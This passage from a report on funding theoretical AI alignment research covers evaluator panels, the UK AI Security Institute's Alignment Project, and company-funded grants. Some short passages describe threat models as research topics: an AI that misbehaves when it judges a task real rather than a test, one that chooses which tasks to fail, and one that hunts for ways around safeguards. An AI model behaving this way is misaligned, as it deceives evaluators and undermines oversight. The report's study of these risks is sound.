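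This is still easier than judging Owen directly. A funder who finds a good evaluator can rely on her for many grants, so the choice is worth more time. Lightcone Commons also plans to show evaluators comments about an applicant from earlier rounds, if the commenters made them widely visible. After several years, a funder with access to these records could look for evaluators who had backed an unpopular project that other experts later valued, which might be the best track record available for conceptual research.

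The evaluators also have a lot in common. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, Habryka's organisation runs it, and Soares leads MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists Soares and Malo Bourgon, also from MIRI, among the six main-track recommenders. Mowshowitz criticises established regranting organisations for making correlated mistakes, and evaluators who read the same website and know each other could make them too. Seven evaluators who share an assumption protect against error much less than the table of independent judgements suggests.

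Tallinn has tried to recruit people who disagree. His 2025 round had separate tracks called Fairness and Freedom, each with its own recommenders. Habryka mentions past grants for longevity research and for advocacy to give rivers legal rights. The study of the NASA robotics challenge also supports using evaluators with different expertise. But a specialist in another field helps Owen only if she can follow his argument or is willing to find someone who can.

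Having evaluators from this community may help conceptual researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares have both warned that outsiders can miss the value of alignment research, so they might be more willing than most to read an argument that a popular plan will fail. But MIRI now puts policy ahead of technical research, so the two may understand Owen's memo and still prefer to fund a campaign. If the memo contradicts something the whole community believes, Owen could struggle to find even one supporter there.

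Some evaluators also belong to organisations that need donations. Soares is president of MIRI, for example, and in *Giving Tuesday*, Mowshowitz and Balsa Research (2026) asked readers for $650,000 for Balsa's work on American shipping law. Habryka places no restrictions on which organisations evaluators may recommend. None of this shows that anyone has favoured their own group, but a funder should ask how her chosen evaluator handles conflicts of interest.

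A less obvious problem is that people may stop speaking frankly to evaluators. Mowshowitz worried that giving away money would spoil his conversations, though he says this hasn't happened at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. An expert would also learn less about Owen from a long argument with him if she controlled $3 million, because he would have a strong reason to let her win.

Donors can also use Lightcone Commons to look for a particular kind of work. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* offers a separate application route sponsored by the organisation Ought, and its applications also enter the standard round. A donor who wanted more conceptual alignment research could set up a similar route and bring in an evaluator who knows the theory. Owen would then know that at least one donor was looking for work like his.

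## Public calls for theoretical alignment research

In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched a fund called the Alignment Project. It published a long list of problems it would like people to solve, some as specific as a gap in the proof of a particular theorem. A researcher who picks one of these doesn't have to persuade the funder that the question matters.

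The fund started with over £15 million. By February 2026, when the institute announced its first 60 grants, the total had reached £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The backers include public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, charitable funders such as Schmidt Sciences, and the companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants for technical alignment and oversight at around $12 million, about a third of the fund's £27 million.

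Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and the average is about £450,000. Owen's $60,000 a year is roughly £45,000, so he would have to ask for slightly more than a year's support to reach the minimum.

He would also have had a lot of competition. The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The successful projects came from eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The published timetable left one week between the application deadline and the first results. If twenty people shared the reading, each had about 40 applications to read that week, though they could have started before the deadline on those that arrived early.

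The government said in February that a second round would open in the summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to run other academic grant programmes. Researchers who had planned their year around the second round had to look for other funding.

### How much of it is theory

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* has eleven headings, ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most experimental. The first five are information theory and cryptography, computational complexity, economics and game theory, probabilistic methods, and learning theory. The later headings include interpretability, benchmarks and AI control, which means limiting the damage an AI system could do even if it tried to cause harm.

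Headings are only a rough guide to grants. Theory's share of the money could also be smaller than its share of the projects, since experiments need computing power. Some experimental grants are substantial. The ELLIS Institute (2026), a research institute in Germany, announced that its grant would support five people full-time for two years to study whether AI models can detect when they are being tested.

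Even a quarter of the fund would be a lot of money for theory. If a researcher costs £100,000 a year including overheads, 27 percent of £27 million pays for about 70 researcher-years. In its catalogue, Arb Research estimated that the whole theory group, excluding agent foundations, had 14 to 73 full-time people. One round could therefore plausibly pay for as much theory as that group produces in a year, and perhaps several times as much. But some grantees would have done related work anyway, and the extra money lasts two years at most unless someone renews it.

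### An economics project and a physics project

Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying economic theory to the control of AI systems. One of their tools is mechanism design, which finds rules that lead self-interested people to behave as the designer wants. An example is the Impact Purchase auction, in which sellers did best by stating their true price. Their other tool is information design, which changes what people know instead of changing the rules.

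One part of the project models how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, and what trade-offs this creates. The other studies "memory design". People can build an AI system to forget things deliberately, which gives them a way to influence its behaviour that they don't have with each other.

An invented example shows why forgetting might help. Suppose a system gains 1 point by misbehaving on a real task but loses 3 points by misbehaving in a test. It comes out ahead on average by misbehaving only if it is more than 75 percent sure the task is real. If half its tasks are tests and it can't tell which, it behaves. But if it remembers enough earlier tests to recognise most new ones, it might be 90 percent sure a particular task is real, and so misbehave. Wiping its memory after every task would make it behave again.

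Other economists can check a theorem about an AI system line by line, and economics journals publish such results. But the proof doesn't establish whether a real AI system weighs gains and losses the way the theorem assumes.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, both at Stanford, want to make the training of AI models more predictable. An optimiser trains a model by repeatedly adjusting the model's internal settings to reduce its errors. This is like a ball rolling over hills and valleys, where lower ground means fewer errors. An ordinary ball loses energy and settles in a valley, but it is hard to predict which one. That matters if two valleys are equally low but the model in one is safe and the model in the other only looks safe.

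Silverstein and a colleague, G. Bruno De Luca, developed an optimiser that acts more like a ball that never loses energy. They designed its movements to follow a known probability distribution. If the distribution gave a 30 percent chance of finding the ball in the safe valley, researchers would at least have a number to try to raise.

The grant pays for tests of the method at a meaningful scale. The team will check whether a change to one part of the transformer makes training faster, and whether being able to predict the outcome also lets people steer it. They may well find that it doesn't. But the experiments should give the funder some evidence either way before the money runs out, which few theory projects can be relied on to do.

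### Asking for a particular proof

The call's most detailed problems concern debate between AI systems in front of a human judge. In a newer version of debate, one system, the prover, breaks a difficult claim into smaller ones. A second system, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true, and the prover selects which to examine further. Researchers have proved that under certain assumptions the prover's claims will mostly be correct.

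UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* points out weaknesses in this result and asks for help with them. For instance, the proof that a suitable estimator exists relies on a procedure that takes exponential time. If the time doubled with every step in an argument, a 60-step argument would take about a billion times as long as a 30-step one. The institute suspects that no faster procedure will work in general and asks researchers to prove this or find a counterexample.

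Either answer would be useful, so this is diagnostic research that also produces a visible result. A proof that no fast procedure exists would be a setback for the method, but a complexity theorist could still publish it in her own field, even if nobody in AI safety ever used it. Being able to publish removes much of the career risk that keeps people away from conceptual alignment work.

One of the fund's aims was to attract such people. Geoffrey Irving, who helped write the original debate proposal, explained the plan in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (Irving, 2025), posted on a forum for users of the proof-checking software Lean. He wrote that the institute wanted more experts in complexity theory and other theoretical fields to work on safety, including people who had never done so before. Newcomers can start much more easily from a stated problem than from a general worry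 about AI.

A list of problems also avoids some of the trouble Open Philanthropy had with MIRI, when reviewers could check the proofs but couldn't tell from them whether the results mattered. The institute decides which problems matter before anyone applies, and specialists can judge whether an applicant is likely to solve them. But a mistake in the list affects many projects at once. For example, the fund may have paid for many correct theorems about debate by the time debate turns out to be a bad approach.

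UK AISI's alignment team notes in a separate agenda that a typical guarantee allows a small rate of failure and treats the failures as random. Suppose a system handles a million tasks and may fail on one in a thousand. If the failures were random, most would fall on unimportant tasks. But a system that chose when to fail could fail on the thousand tasks where failure does the most damage and still satisfy the guarantee. The institute says it wants to fund theory that addresses this problem.

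Some of the fund's advisers think proofs are especially suitable for alignment. UK AISI quotes Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University, who argues that provable guarantees suit cases where a solution has to withstand "optimization pressure". An AI system that searches hard for a way around a safeguard may find one that no tester thought of. A proof covers every strategy within its assumptions, so the system would have to exploit a flaw in those assumptions instead.

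### Work that comes before the theorem

Someone has to notice that an assumption is wrong, which is Owen's kind of work, before anyone can be asked to repair it. For example, the theorems about debate assume that both systems know certain fragile steps, where one error can ruin everything that follows. In its list, the institute calls this assumption unrealistic for debates in ordinary language, and asks researchers to formalise the idea that deliberate mistakes are easier to guard against than accidental ones.

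UK AISI explains that some parts of the agenda are more detailed than others largely because its own teams and collaborators have worked on them. People who already had jobs therefore did most of the early thinking, and the fund mostly pays people who can develop it further.

The agenda leaves some room for earlier-stage work. The complexity page lists 34 example problems under eight topics, but none under the ninth, "Moonshots", which covers whether there are other ways of building advanced AI that would credibly reduce the danger, and how hard they would be. The institute also welcomes proposals outside its list. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) states no preference between theory and experiment, and the institute accepts non-technical proposals too.

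However, every proposal has to pass the same five tests, which appear in UK AISI's *How to apply*:

| Test | What the institute looks for | How Owen might do |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | A well-defined problem that fits the fund's aims | Well, if he can name the assumption he doubts |
| Feasibility | Clear objectives, methods and expected outcomes | Badly, if he can't say yet what he will find |
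| Innovation | More than a small improvement on existing work | Well |
| Actionability | Clear, tangible outputs and a way for others to use them | Uncertain, since his main output may be advice to drop a plan |
| Team | Expertise and a record of finishing similar work | Badly, with only one memo to show |

An applicant has to pass all five tests, so a brilliant idea can't make up for a vague plan. The accepted deliverables include papers, code, simulations, experiments and prototypes. Owen could write a decent application by proposing to turn his memo into a paper and, if the assumption he attacks appears in a theorem, to look for a counterexample. But someone who only suspects that researchers are asking the wrong question would find it hard to fill in the form. MIRI's early writing about value alignment, which Open Philanthropy later rewarded, would probably have failed the test for tangible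 outputs.

Once a project starts, the institute normally pays monthly in arrears, against milestones. If a team can't finish and has no good reason, the funder may end the grant or ask for part of the money back. A researcher who discovers in the third month that the original question was confused has made progress but missed the next milestone. Whether this counts as a good reason probably depends on how well the staff member following the project understands it.

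Those staff members, called research sponsors, are one of the programme's better features. Each shortlisted applicant spends several weeks improving the proposal with a sponsor who knows alignment. A sponsor could help a mathematician see which version of a problem matters, or help Owen turn a complaint into a testable claim. The sponsor has no vote on the final panel, because the institute wants to avoid advocacy bias, but by then may have made the proposal clear enough for others to judge.

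These conditions make sense for public money. A government department has to show what it bought, and a promise to think about AI for two years would be hard to defend in Parliament. A funder with more freedom could pay people for the earlier work of studying confused questions and adding the clearer ones to a list like the institute's. Most of these people would prove few theorems. The funder could judge them partly by whether good mathematicians took up their problems, though mathematicians might choose some problems because they are elegant rather than important.

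### OpenAI's contribution

Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* dates the announcement to 19 February 2026. The contribution was worth about £5.6 million, or a fifth of the fund. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives a good argument for research outside the company. AI companies have an advantage in work that needs their latest models and a lot of computing power, but not in many other kinds of research. OpenAI says it wants to support conceptual, theoretical and "blue-sky" ideas that may not fit any one organisation's plans.

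It also says that today's dominant methods may not scale as expected. If they don't, research that shares their assumptions will fail along with them, so it helps to have some people already working on something else. Open Philanthropy had a similar reason for valuing MIRI's pessimists in 2016.

The money isn't reserved for blue-sky research, however. OpenAI says that it funds more of the projects the institute had already vetted, without creating a new selection process or influencing the existing one. At the average grant size, £5.6 million covers about twelve extra projects. These had to pass the same five tests as the rest, so the most speculative ideas had probably been rejected already. To help people who can't yet state their problem, OpenAI could have asked for a separate budget with different tests. Its own Safety Fellowship doesn't meet this need either, because it favours empirical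 work.

Leaving the selection to the institute is an important safeguard because a company that chose the projects itself might avoid researchers likely to find fault with its safety plans. Even if it didn't, researchers might expect it to and choose less contentious topics. The safeguard is only partial because the application rules let each funder in the coalition score proposals by its own criteria. OpenAI has said it doesn't influence selection, but outsiders could more easily trust a general rule barring companies that fund the research from scoring proposals.

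Company money can also disappear when business gets worse or priorities change. Capacity's *OpenAI, Microsoft boost UK Alignment Project* reported that some in the industry warned against relying too much on big foreign technology firms. The person it quoted runs Civo, a British cloud competitor of Microsoft and Amazon, so he had his own reasons to worry. But a theorist whose work needs ten years would be unwise to count on a one-off gift, whoever gave it.

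### Open Philanthropy's call

Open Philanthropy also invited proposals for technical safety research in 2025. *A Call for AI Safety Research* divided the field into research areas, each with suggested projects and its own eligibility criteria. Applicants began with an expression of interest. Those new to safety could first read about the threats the research was meant to address, which would help a mathematician or computer scientist from another field see why the foundation cared about a question.

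As with the British call, applicants know in advance what the funder considers relevant. The separate criteria help researchers who already work in one of the areas. Owen would have had to find an area that covered the plan he was criticising, and then show that his argument met that area's criteria. An objection to how the funder had divided up the field would have been harder to fit into any one area.

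### Grants paid in computing time

In August 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offered grants of up to $50,000 for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The grants are credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models. The company's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests mostly experiments, such as training a model to defend against cyberattacks and then measuring whether it also got better at carrying them out. According to the company's *Safety Research Grants*, a proposal needed only a one-page summary, the researchers' CVs and some basic details, and the company planned to review all proposals within a week of the deadline.

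One of the company's suggested topics is how to build safeguards that survive further training, and it says that negative or impossibility results could also help. A theorist might well prove such a result, but she mainly needs funding for her time, which Tinker credits don't pay for. Suppose Ruth plans to spend $50,000 on training models, while Owen needs only $500 worth of training to illustrate a point. Even if the company were completely neutral between their proposals, its grant would be worth a hundred times as much to Ruth.

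Credits are a sensible gift for a company that sells computing services. They probably cost it less than their face value, they introduce researchers to its product, and they help the many academics who can't afford large experiments. But the company has offered money for other research. Three months earlier, in May, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* (2026) had offered $100,000 per project, plus $25,000 in credits, for work on how people and AI systems interact in real time. Some of that work concerned safety, but a theorist studying the limits of safeguards would have been better off with the May terms, which included cash, than with the August ones.

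The Alignment Project offers computing credits too, but it also pays salaries, so a theorist who doesn't need the credits can still use a grant. BlueDot Impact's experience suggests that funding more than computing is useful. It reported in *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* that most of its first 77 small grants had paid for computing and access to AI models, typically a few hundred dollars at a time. It considered some of the grants that didn't fit this pattern among its most valuable. BlueDot was judging its own choices, but a funder with only credits to give could not have made those grants.
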